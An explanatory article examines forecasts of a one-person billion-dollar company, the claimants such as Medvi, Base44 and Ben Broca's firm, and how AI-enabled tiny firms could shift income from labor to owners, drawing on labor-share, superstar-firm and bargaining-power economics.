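# The one-person billion-dollar company and the concentration of AI returns

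## What did Altman predict, and what would count as a one-person billion-dollar company?

A one-person billion-dollar company is a company worth at least $1 billion whose only worker is its founder. It is also called a "solo unicorn", because investors call a privately held startup valued at $1 billion or more a "unicorn". Bilanz's *Solo-Unicorn* (2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, similarly defines it as a billion-dollar firm whose single employee is the chief executive. In June 2026 the magazine still described such a firm as something AI might soon make possible.

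Technology executives like the idea of a one-person billion-dollar company as a measure of how much one person can do with AI. It worries other people because a company that earns a lot and employs almost nobody pays nearly all of its income to its owner.

### The bet and the forecasts around it

The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian in an interview that his group chat with other technology chief executives had a "betting pool" on when the first "one-person billion-dollar company" would appear. He said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen".

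Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reported the exchange in Fortune on 4 February 2024 and placed the interview at "a September conference", so Altman most likely made the remark in September 2023. Later accounts often date it to 2024, as Nolan (2026) does in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*. As quoted, the prediction is loose, because Altman gives no year of his own and doesn't say who counts as a worker or who decides what the company is worth.

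James Currier, a partner at the venture capital firm NFX, had already published a more cautious version of the prediction. In his blog post *The 3-Person Unicorn Startup*, which Confino dates to July (presumably 2023), Currier argued that three very talented people with AI tools could take a software business past $100 million in yearly revenue. One would be a founder with an aggressive vision, another a "numbers person" who looks after the data, and the third a "words person" who picks the best of what the AI models write. Currier told Confino that he preferred three people to one partly because founders who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

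Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, predicted that the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would exist in 2026. He was answering a question from Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer and a co-founder of Instagram, at the company's first developer conference in May 2025. Krieger agreed. The exchange took a few seconds near the end of the session, according to the automatic transcript in Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*. Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company* reported the same answer soon afterwards.

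Retellings often add that Amodei was 70 to 80 percent confident, but the figure is hearsay without a recording or first-hand report to support it. Meaning in the Age of AI's *The Billion-Dollar Employee* attributes to him both the figure and a list of likely sectors (proprietary trading, developer tools and automated customer service), but cites no source for either. Neither appears in the exchange with Krieger or in Benzinga's report. An attendee's notes, Creator Economy's *Claude 4 and 10 Takeaways from Anthropic's First AI Summit*, place the prediction in a private press session. Amodei may have said more there, but the notes don't include a percentage either.

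Amodei repeated the forecast, which has a deadline of 31 December 2026, at the following year's conference on 6 May 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026), he said that two-person companies built with AI had already passed $1 billion in valuation. Unofficial notes on the talk, daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), also quote him as saying this, but their summary values the two-person companies at only hundreds of millions of dollars. In the quotation, he also mentions a one-person company worth several hundred million dollars and calls the seven months left in the year "an eternity on the exponential". Neither account names the companies.

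All of these forecasters have an interest in the outcome. Altman and Amodei sell the tools a solo founder would use, and Currier invests in startups. Their forecasts are evidence of what well-informed insiders expect, but they also promote the forecasters' own businesses.

### Which work the agents would take over

As a startup grows, writing the product, answering customers, finding new ones and keeping the books normally each become the work of a department. AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If they can do the departments' work, the founder doesn't have to hire people for it. Currier's list of such work in the NFX post covers software development, sales prospecting, marketing campaigns, customer service, accounting, legal work, data analysis and tax filing. He pictured the founder as a plate spinner, setting up a system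 for each job and returning now and then to keep it going.

Currier also expected the savings to compound, because a company with fewer people needs fewer meetings, less recruiting and less office space. He called this "allometric scaling", a term from biology for how traits such as heart rate change with an animal's size. A smaller payroll also means that the founder raises less money from investors and keeps more of the shares. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* quotes Amodei's 2026 argument that a person with an idea once had to spend years gathering resources before acting on it, but now one person or a tiny team can start at once.

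Nolan gives the example of Maor Shlomo, who had earlier built a company of more than 100 people before starting Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing it to a chatbot. He tracked which tasks took up his time and then automated them. His agents sorted user feedback into product ideas, searched the site for design faults and ran quality tests, work that a product manager, a test engineer and a developer would usually do. Another program turned each day's new code into marketing posts. He also built a customer support bot, but shut it down after two weeks because he found he needed to read the complaints himself. With nobody else to watch the servers overnight, he set an alarm for every two or three hours.

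Currier and Alex Gurevich, an investor at Javelin Venture Partners, told Confino that consumer software was the most likely field. A founder can build such a product once and update it occasionally, and most of the remaining work is finding users. Gurevich said business customers are harder to serve alone because they expect regular support and stronger security. He also suggested online retail direct to consumers, with AI supplying product ideas, advertising and market research. This is hard to reconcile with Currier's point that makers of physical goods need separate operations for procurement, manufacturing and sales. An online shop can have one worker only if other companies make, store and ship the goods, so its orders would still depend on the work of many people employed elsewhere.

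Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design startup Muse, told Confino that AI could not close a sale with a major client or choose the right design, and he guessed that a salesperson would found the first solo unicorn. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI, expected founders to keep the most critical tasks for themselves, such as reading a contract with a major client, where one mistake could ruin the company.

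Those opinions date from early 2024. The tools have improved enormously since, but the list has held up fairly well. In May 2025 Amodei said that customers had seen Anthropic's newest model work alone on tasks that take people six or seven hours, yet he expected human quality control to remain important. A year later, according to InfoQ, he named design quality and security review among the parts of software engineering that were slowing down, close to what Sutera and Dhar had picked out. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, ran an experiment with Microsoft in which business students tried to build startups with AI agents. He told Nolan that the agents did single tasks well, but that without specialists the students were taking the quality of the output on faith.

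Eggers also said that a lean startup's AI bill can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, which is comparable to the salaries it replaces. But a founder can cut back computing power more easily than staff, and does not have to give up shares for it.

None of this guarantees customers. Angela Jiang, who heads product for Anthropic's developer platform, said in May 2026 that one person already had the technical means to build a billion-dollar company, but that success would depend on whether the idea caught on (Eastern Eye, *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge*). The argument seems weakest here, because cheap agents lower the cost of building for competitors too, and a company that anyone could copy in a month is hard to value at $1 billion.

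### Small companies before generative AI

Very small companies reached very high prices well before the current tools existed. Confino and Nolan give these figures, to which the last column adds a simple division:

| Company | Workers at sale | Sale price | Price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram (2012) | about 13 | $1 billion | $77 million |
| WhatsApp (2014) | about 55 | up to $19 billion | $345 million |
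| Mojang, maker of Minecraft (2014) | about 40 | $2.5 billion | $63 million |
| Plenty of Fish (2015) | about 75 | $575 million | $8 million |

The figures vary a little by source. Currier gives 12 people for Instagram, and 50 people and $21 billion for WhatsApp. On either set of numbers, a one-person company worth $1 billion would have roughly two and a half to three times WhatsApp's value per worker. That is a big increase, though smaller than the phrase "one-person billion-dollar company" suggests.

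Plenty of Fish, a dating website, is the closest precedent for the one-person part. In 2008 its founder, Markus Frind, was its only employee, and the site made $10 million in profit. But he had about 75 employees by the time he sold the company to Match Group for a little over half a billion dollars.

One-person businesses are common. Nolan cites 2022 US Census Bureau data showing that 29.8 million American companies had no employees and about $1.7 trillion in combined revenue, or around $57,000 each. New companies that do have employees have also been getting smaller. According to Eggers, a one-year-old company had seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago, and three or four by the early 2020s. Nolan links the decline partly to technology and partly to the ease of hiring outside contractors.

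### What would count

Altman has since said that he won the bet, citing a company called Medvi. His remark did not define the terms that determine whether a company counts.

The billion dollars could refer to valuation or to revenue. Valuation is what investors or a buyer agree the whole company is worth, and revenue is its yearly sales. Confino takes Altman to mean valuation, which is also the measure that defines a "unicorn". A $1 billion valuation is easier to reach than $1 billion in revenue. Meaning in the Age of AI puts the price of a fast-growing subscription software company at 10 to 20 times its yearly revenue, so $50 million to $100 million in sales could be enough. But a company with $1 billion in sales may be worth much less than that if most of the money goes to suppliers and advertisers, leaving little profit. The test here is a price that an investor or buyer has actually agreed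 to.

It also matters who counts as a worker. Krieger asked about one human "employee", and a founder can satisfy that wording while paying dozens of contractors. Sutera anticipated this, saying that he would "put an asterisk next to" a founder who reached the mark with hired designers and coders, impressive as that would be, and reserve full credit for "a true one-man shop". Every company buys something from others, if only computing power, so banning all outside help would rule out every company. A workable rule would allow products that a supplier sells in the same form to thousands of customers, such as accounting software, and give an asterisk to any founder who relies on people doing work specifically for the company.

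A solo founder is also different from a solo company. A solo founder starts a company without co-founders, but may later hire hundreds of people. Meaning in the Age of AI reports that solo founders started 36.3 percent of new startups in 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how many people those startups employ. Nolan describes one consultant who built her software with AI as the "only full-time employee", which would still be accurate if she also used part-timers or contractors.

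Finally, a company may be worth $1 billion for a day or for years. Shlomo sold Base44 to the website company Wix for $80 million within months of its launch, because he thought he could not make it a global business without Wix's marketing expertise. A founder who did the same at $1 billion would meet the literal terms of Altman's bet. But it would still be unclear whether one person can run a company of that size, since the buyer's staff would take over.

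Tracking who gets the money requires a different measure. Nolan reports a concern that the wealth from successful startups could flow to fewer and fewer people, and Altman had written before the bet that AI would shift power from labor to capital. Economists follow such shifts using the labor share, the part of output or income that workers receive as wages and benefits, with the rest going to owners. If a company has $10 million of value added (its sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services) and pays its workers $6 million, its labor share is 60 percent.

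Contractors also complicate this measure because their fees usually count as purchases from other firms. A founder who replaces ten employees with ten contractors therefore lowers the company's labor share, even if the contractors earn what the employees did.

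## Has anyone built one?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known one-person company has a valuation of $1 billion or more that an investor or buyer has agreed to. Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online, is the claimant that convinced Altman. Its sales are very large, but it has two employees and no valuation. The other claimants are much smaller.

### Medvi's sales and staff

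Matthew Gallagher opened Medvi in September 2024 after two months of preparation, having spent $20,000 on software and the first month's marketing. The company sells GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. It won 300 customers in its first month and had 250,000 by the end of 2025. That year it made about $65 million in profit on $401 million in sales. The main account of the company is the New York Times profile of 2 April 2026, available in full as The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026). The Times had access to Medvi's accounts to verify its revenue and profits, so these figures are better supported than most startups' claims.

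The billion-dollar figure in the headlines was a sales forecast. Gallagher was on course for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026, according to the profile, and the Times called Medvi a "$1.8 billion company". Altman told the newspaper by email that he appeared to have won his bet and "would like to meet the guy". The payments news site PYMNTS headlined its story *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*.

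But the $1.8 billion was a projection of one year's sales, not a valuation. The Times noted that Medvi had raised no outside money, had no official valuation and was "technically not" a one-person billion-dollar company. The projection also assumed a lot more growth. Gallagher said Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year.

Medvi could still be worth $1 billion, which would be about 15 times its 2025 profit. If sales did reach $1.8 billion in 2026 at the same margin, that price would be less than four times the year's profit. But a buyer would have to believe that the sales would last, and Medvi's legal troubles make that hard to judge.

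Medvi clearly has too many workers to count as a one-person company. Gallagher hired his brother Elliot, who filters his messages so that Gallagher can concentrate on his priorities. He also hired two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and agencies that buy advertising. These contractors and firms work on Medvi's own affairs, so even without Elliot, calling it a one-person company would require a qualification.

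Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply Medvi with doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. CareValidate's product is close to a ready-made telehealth business, with software that connects a seller's customers to doctors who write prescriptions and pharmacies that fill them. Other sellers can rent the same service, which makes it more like accounting software than a hired team, but it still depends on doctors and pharmacists treating Medvi's customers. Fees to these platforms were Medvi's largest expense, ahead of marketing and software.

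Revenue per employee overstates Medvi's efficiency relative to Hims & Hers, an older company in the same market, because Medvi's figure leaves out everyone who works for its suppliers. Hims had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $1 million per employee, while Medvi had about $200 million per employee.

Gallagher used AI for much of the remaining work, including writing the website's code and text, making images and videos for advertisements, answering customers and analysing the company's performance. His previous startup, which sold watches by subscription, had hired 60 people and never made a profit.

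The AI tools also made mistakes. The customer service chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and offered hair-loss drugs that Medvi didn't sell. When customers asked for a person, it transferred them to his phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before connecting programs from OpenLoop and CareValidate to handle them. As the company grew, he also moved from AI accounting tools to an accounting firm, and from a legal website to a law firm. The forecasters had described the opposite shift, and his choices suggest he found the automated versions inadequate once large sums were at stake.

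### The FDA warning, the invented doctors and the lawsuits

On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter. The letter concerned compounded drugs, which are a pharmacy's own versions of a medicine and are not approved by the FDA. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, quotes the agency's two main objections, which were that the website falsely suggested Medvi made the drugs itself and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency said it could seize products or go to court if Medvi did not correct the violations.

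Gallagher replied in a statement on 8 April that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". He said the website in question, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer paid for sending customers to Medvi. Medvi's own site is medvi.org. The evidence fits this explanation poorly. The FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, found that medvi.org had displayed the same Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025, when the FDA recorded the violations. Medvi did not answer when she asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site. In the company's favour, she confirmed that many other telehealth companies received similar warnings.

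On 3 April, Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms, many under the names of doctors who appeared not to exist, including "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates placed "maybe 30%" of the advertising, and that company policy was either to label actors and AI images playing doctors or not to use them. After reporters asked questions, the number of advertisements fell to about 2,800. In his statement, Gallagher said Medvi had only recently learned of the AI-made doctors and had now banned them. But Medvi had already disclosed in small print on its website that people in its advertisements might be "actors or AI portraying doctors".

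Some of the patients shown on Medvi's site were also invented. In May 2025 the news site Futurism found that before-and-after weight-loss pictures on the site were old photographs of other people with the faces changed by AI. Gallagher acknowledged to the Times that the original website had used such pictures. Tzvi Doron, a doctor named on the site, told Futurism he had nothing to do with the company.

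There are several legal complaints, and they differ in how directly they involve Medvi:

- A proposed class action from March 2026 accuses Medvi of benefiting from affiliates' spam emails. The plaintiffs seek $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people. That would be at least $100 million, more than all the profit Medvi had made by April.
- A suit from November 2025 targets OpenLoop and a pharmacy over tablets of the weight-loss drug tirzepatide, which has FDA approval only as an injection. According to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*, the plaintiff says he bought a month's supply through Medvi for $279.99. Medvi is not a defendant.
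- In September 2025 the National Consumers League and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies, as Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* reports.

The Times later added the FDA letter and the spam case to its profile. It wrote in an editor's note, "Our piece should have included that information" (reproduced in Harrison Dupré, *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*).

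A larger threat to Medvi's value is that the law may prohibit sales of its main product. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs, with some exceptions, including during shortages. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Many sellers then switched to versions with an added ingredient, such as vitamin B12. On 1 April 2026, the day before the profile, the FDA said that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents why the mixture makes a significant difference for the patient.

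The agency sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). Medvi was still in business at the end of June, when a paid advertisement, *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), promoted its erectile dysfunction treatment. Gallagher had told the Times that he expected men's health products to overtake weight-loss drugs within months, which would make Medvi less dependent on the compounding rules.

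The research firm Forrester is harsher in *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, arguing that deceptive marketing is not the kind of AI efficiency the story was supposed to illustrate. That is partly right, though Medvi also used AI for ordinary programming and customer service. Nobody has worked out how much of the $401 million came from advertisements with invented doctors or patients, so for now Medvi is poor evidence of what an honest founder could sell with the same tools.

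### Broca, Base44 and OpenClaw

Ben Broca comes much closer to working alone. In December 2025 he founded a company that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, and he runs it from his living room in Sausalito, California, with no employees. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July, reports 10,000 paying customers and expected revenue of $10 million for 2026. AI tools answer his email, help write and debug his code, sign up new users and issue refunds.

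Broca has also raised $30 million, but the summary doesn't give the valuation. At 10 to 20 times revenue, the company would be worth $100 million to $200 million. Even that may be too high, because Anthropic charged him by usage for its Claude models, and for many customers the charges came to more than they paid him. He has since switched to free Chinese models, which still need computing power to run. On the other hand, he estimates that he has saved millions of dollars in engineers' salaries.

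Maor Shlomo sold Base44, a service for building software, to Wix for $80 million. This is the clearest valuation in the group because a buyer paid it, but it is less than a tenth of a billion dollars. Shlomo ran the company alone for most of the six months before the sale, and had taken on a small team by the time he sold it.

Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw is a different case because it was a free, open-source AI agent with no large business attached. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation and stay open source. Altman also announced a hire and said OpenAI would support the project. Neither man gave a price, though some accounts treat the move as a purchase of OpenClaw by OpenAI. OpenAI may have offered Steinberger a great deal of money, but his pay would not establish the value of a company.

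### How common are large one-person businesses?

According to 凤凰网科技, the payments company Stripe found thousands of one-person businesses with more than $1 million in revenue among its customers. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number with more than $10 million roughly tripled. This is the best evidence that Broca is part of a trend, and the faster growth in the higher group suggests that the largest solo businesses are pulling further ahead. In November 2026, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) still presented the million-dollar one-person company as a prospect, although Stripe had already counted thousands when measured by revenue.

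Stripe's figures measure revenue, not profit or valuation, and include only businesses that use Stripe. A business with one operator may still pay contractors. Even $10 million in revenue would put a company in Broca's range, well below $1 billion.

Startups use Carta's software to record who owns their stock. In Carta's data, the proportion of new startups with a solo founder rose from 23.7 percent in 2019 to 36.3 percent in the first half of 2025. These companies may still have employees, because Carta counts only founders. The Chinese column *AI智能体集群普及，会不会催生出更多的一人独角兽公司？* (小账本大生活, 2026) describes the later figure as a worldwide share, but the data cover only companies that Carta has records for. AI cannot explain the whole increase, because the period begins more than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

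US business applications come closer to measuring plans to work without employees. Applications from people who intend to hire have stayed roughly flat, while other applications have risen. Taylor Bowley, an economist at the Bank of America Institute, found the largest increase in the information industry, which includes software. Applications there rose by nearly 45 percent in a year, and the share of applicants planning to hire fell more than in any other industry.

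Economists read this as a strong sign that one-person businesses are growing quickly. But the Census Bureau does not track them separately in this data, and an application is only a plan. Many applicants will never make a sale, and some who expect to work alone will hire later. The flat line for planned hiring could also have two explanations. Founders who would once have hired may now be working alone, while other founders who plan to hire take their place. Or the new solo businesses may be ones that nobody would have started before.

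### Why more output does not mean more sales

AI has made software much easier to produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan summarised the results in September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

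A solo founder has to turn code into a finished product, then get people to notice it and want it. If AI speeds up only the coding, the founder spends more time on the other steps while competing with more new products for about the same number of users. However, the study describes programmers in general, and one exceptional company would be enough for Altman to win his bet.

Medvi shows how much marketing can matter. Gallagher entered a market where many Americans already wanted cheap GLP-1 drugs, and he still spent more on marketing than on software. Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised him, credited his success to his marketing knowledge and skill with AI.

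Success also attracts imitators. Gallagher himself took a business model that Hims and Ro had developed and rebuilt it with AI and rented medical services. The plaintiffs in the tirzepatide case allege that OpenLoop was behind at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts, including Medvi's. If so, Medvi's advantage was mainly its advertising and existing customers, and a competitor could try to win those customers with its own advertising.

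The number of potential competitors is growing. A San Francisco programme that funds solo technology founders received 4,500 applications for its latest ten places, almost five times as many as when it began in May 2025. Troy Johnston, who works alone in Orlando, used AI to write an app that helps people get the most from their credit card benefits. The app earns him about $3,000 a month in profit and is still growing, but he told the Journal he worried that others could now build the same thing just as easily.

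## How could companies with few workers shift income and power from labor to owners?

An economy's labor share is the average of its firms' labor shares, weighted by each firm's value added. It falls if firms replace workers with machines, or if customers move to firms that had few workers from the start.

Suppose that ordinary firms produce 90 percent of an economy's value added and pay 60 percent of it to workers, while nearly workerless firms produce the other 10 percent and pay 5 percent. The labor share is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 percent. If the nearly workerless firms grow to 20 percent of value added, the labor share falls to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49 percent, although no firm has changed how it divides its income. If those firms stayed at 10 percent, ordinary firms would have to replace enough workers to cut the share they pay to labor from 60 to about 54 percent to produce the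 same fall.

One billion-dollar company can't visibly change this average. In the example, each percentage point of value added that moves to workerless firms lowers the labor share by 0.55 points. In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States', about $545 billion of value added would have to move to lower the labor share by one point. A young software company worth $1 billion may have value added of $100 million or less, so that shift would take more than 5,000 such companies.

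### Superstar firms

Business was moving to firms with low labor shares long before generative AI. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) traced the shift in US Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012. Superstar firms are highly productive and take a large part of their market with few workers relative to their sales.

In their model, a firm's labor share is α/m, where α measures how much production depends on labor and m is the markup, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.7, a firm with a markup of 1.1 pays workers 64 percent of its value added, and one with a markup of 1.5 pays them 47 percent. The most productive firms have the lowest costs, so they can win customers with low prices and still earn a high markup. They also spread fixed staff costs, such as a head office, over more sales, which further reduces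 their labor share. Anything that helps these firms grow at the expense of others, such as online price comparison or software that pays off only at large scale, lowers the average labor share.

But tougher competition also lowers each firm's markup, which raises its labor share. Which effect is larger depends on how much firms differ in productivity, and under one standard assumption the two effects cancel exactly.

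In US manufacturing, workers' pay and benefits fell by 18.5 percentage points as a share of value added over the thirty years, mainly because business shifted among surviving firms towards those with lower labor shares. These shifts lowered the overall share by 18.7 points, while the average surviving firm's labor share barely changed. Closures lowered the overall share by another 5.5 points, and new firms raised it by 5.9. Outside manufacturing, Autor and colleagues could compare only payroll with sales, but business also moved towards firms with low payrolls relative to sales.

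This is a mixed precedent for tiny AI companies. New firms raised the labor share, presumably because they charged low prices and accepted thin margins to win customers. The superstars also employed many people. Firms with more than 5,000 workers increased their share of US employment from 28 percent in 1987 to 34 percent in 2016. Medvi, which had a high margin and almost no payroll in its second year, breaks the usual pattern for new firms. A literal one-person company might not appear in such a study, because the census data cover only businesses with employees.

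### Replacing workers, and what happens to wages

Whether cheaper AI lowers the labor share inside firms depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 2, firms use four times as much AI per worker and spend twice as much on AI relative to wages. If it is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much AI per worker, and spending on AI relative to wages falls by almost 30 percent. If it is exactly 1, the division of spending stays the same. On this reasoning, cheaper AI lowers the labor share only if the elasticity is above 1.

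Autor and colleagues note that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in general are below 1, though economists find it hard to measure. AI agents may differ from the buildings and machinery those estimates cover. Anyone who forecasts a one-person billion-dollar company is in effect predicting a very high elasticity, at least in some kinds of business.

The labor share can fall whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. This can happen when business moves between firms, or when AI takes over tasks that only people could do before and not enough new work for people appears.

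Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is 2 and workers start with 53 percent of income. With hours and other capital held fixed, 10 percent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent. Because wages grow more slowly than output, the labor share falls from 53 to roughly 52.5 percent. Wages would fall only if the elasticity exceeded about 3.

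Yango considers values above 3 implausible based on existing estimates. That is reasonable for past automation, but an agent that could do everything an employee does would be a near-perfect substitute, and the model predicts lower wages in that case.

Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They note that the hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. In the earlier example, where the share falls from 54.5 to 49 percent, the average wage still rises if output per hour grows by more than about 11 percent. Using data from 1954 to 2019, they estimate that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth. The exact figure deserves caution because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the unit of measurement.

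Autor and Kausik's result also assumes competitive markets. They expect wages to fall too if the labor share falls because firms use market power to take more from customers or workers. A tiny company therefore increases what people can buy with their wages if it offers the same product for less, but not if it profits from misleading advertisements or a captive market.

### Where Medvi's money went

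PYMNTS compares Medvi's sales, margin and headcount with those of Hims & Hers, and the figures show how much a small payroll can hide. The last two rows are calculated from the sales and margins.

| 2025 | Medvi | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2 | 2,442 |
| Sales | $401 million | $2.4 billion |
| Profit margin | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Profit | about $65 million | about $132 million |
| Suppliers, advertising, pay and other costs | about $336 million | about $2.27 billion |

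Medvi's own labor share is close to zero. If its payroll were $1 million, a guess for illustration, workers would receive about 1.5 percent of the value added. If Hims employees cost an average of $120,000 each, also a guess, Hims's labor share would be nearly 70 percent, leaving aside interest, taxes and wear on equipment.

Much of this gap could exist because the doctors, pharmacists and shipping staff behind Medvi's sales work for its suppliers. Their wages come out of the $336 million and count towards the suppliers' labor shares.

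Profit per dollar of sales is a better comparison because it depends less on who employs whom. Medvi's owner kept about 16 cents of each dollar, and the owners of Hims kept 5.5 cents. On $401 million of sales, Medvi's margin produces about $43 million more profit than the Hims margin would. Some of that difference may be what Hims spends on staff. But Medvi may also spend less on offices or expansion, and its invented doctors and patients may have brought in customers an honest seller would not have won. The figures also don't show how the suppliers divided their money between wages and profit, or how much went to advertising platforms, which employ few people relative to their sales.

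Gallagher also works at Medvi, so part of the $65 million is pay for his own labor. In a literal one-person company, the labor share depends largely on whether the founder takes the money as salary or profit. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that such choices explain only a minority of the past decline in the US labor share, but they could matter much more for solo companies. It's more useful to compare one founder's income with that of all the people a conventional company would have hired.

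### Bargaining power

Workers have bargaining power when their employer would lose money if they quit or went on strike. In a simple textbook model, the wage is halfway between that loss and the worker's best offer elsewhere. Suppose a worker's departure would cost a firm $150,000 a year and the worker's best outside offer is $80,000. The wage is then $115,000. If an AI agent can cover enough of the job to reduce the firm's loss to $100,000, the worker keeps the job but the wage falls to $90,000. If other employers are also hiring less and the outside offer drops to $60,000, the worker is still employed but the wage falls to $80,000.

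Companies with few workers could hold down pay at companies with many, because they have few employees who could strike and they reduce the number of competing job offers by taking business from larger employers. In March, Fortune (2026) reported Altman as saying that new startups were deliberately avoiding large headcounts and spending on computing power instead. He had also met entrepreneurs in India who were trying to build "zero person" startups, with AI writing the software and handling legal work and customer support.

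The argument is weaker for the few people such a company needs. A three-person company loses a third of its staff when one person leaves, so that person may be able to demand a lot of money or shares. A company that outsources its operations is also exposed to work stoppages at its suppliers. If the doctors and pharmacists Medvi relies on stopped work, Medvi would soon have nothing to sell. But they would have to bargain with their own employers rather than with Medvi, which could try to move its orders to another supplier.

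AI may also give workers a new alternative to employment. An employee who could earn $100,000 running a business alone has a reason to refuse a job that pays $90,000. This helps only people who can find customers, and the average American business without employees took in $57,000 in 2022, before costs. For most workers, the option of working alone is probably a poor substitute for a second employer competing to hire them.

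### Who would keep the profits?

If starting a company becomes cheap, more people can own one, and some of the income that moves from wages to profits may go to former employees. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that receive both wages and a share of the profits from automation. In the model, automation lowers total household consumption in an economy with concentrated ownership, poor retraining and rapid loss of value in old equipment, but raises it in one with broader ownership and larger productivity gains. Recent US data place the country near the boundary between these two cases.

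Bayraktar changes several assumptions at once, so the comparison doesn't show that broad ownership would be enough. Making companies cheap to start doesn't guarantee broad ownership either, because thousands of people may start similar companies while a handful get most of the sales.

Competition could also pass the gains to customers. When a rival copies a product, the founder has to cut the price or lose sales. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. This is a strong reason to doubt that a solo founder would keep all the gains from AI, especially for software that others can rebuild in weeks. However, 2 percent of a very large gain can still make one person extremely rich, and low prices don't fully make up for a lost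 salary.

Solo founders must also pay for the AI itself, and Ben Broca's bills show that these fees can exceed the revenue from some customers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models such fees as a rent, meaning income that the owner of an AI model earns because others can't easily supply the same thing. He assumes in his simulation that this rent is about an eighth of the economy's output and could reach a quarter if AI companies gain more pricing power. If these assumptions are roughly right, much of the money saved on wages would go to the shareholders of a few AI companies rather than to the solo founder, which would concentrate wealth further. Competition among AI suppliers, including from the free Chinese models that Broca switched to, would limit this.

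### When governments need fewer workers

Some writers extend the bargaining argument from employers to governments. States have had practical reasons to educate people and keep them healthy, because their work produces the income that states tax. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, would weaken society's incentives to care about people and make those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. The essay focuses more on the position of humanity as a whole than on inequality between rich and poor.

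A version of the essay became part of a series called *The Intelligence Curse*, named after the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's participation, so if AI replaces that participation, humanity could gradually lose its influence without any AI seizing power.

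Autor and Kausik accept that the danger is real but offer Norway as a counterexample. Norway has large oil revenues, but it is a democracy and invests the profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that countries should set up such arrangements before the money arrives. The political argument also holds only if AI does most of an economy's work. A few thousand tiny companies would not bring that about by themselves, though they might be an early sign of it.

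### What Altman and Amodei propose

The forecasters themselves expect income to move towards owners. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman wrote that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" and that most people would be worse off unless policy adapted. He also expected AI to make goods much cheaper, because labor is a large part of their cost. To share the gains, he proposed an annual 2.5 percent tax on the value of large companies and private land. Companies would pay in shares and landowners in cash, and a national fund would pay every adult citizen.

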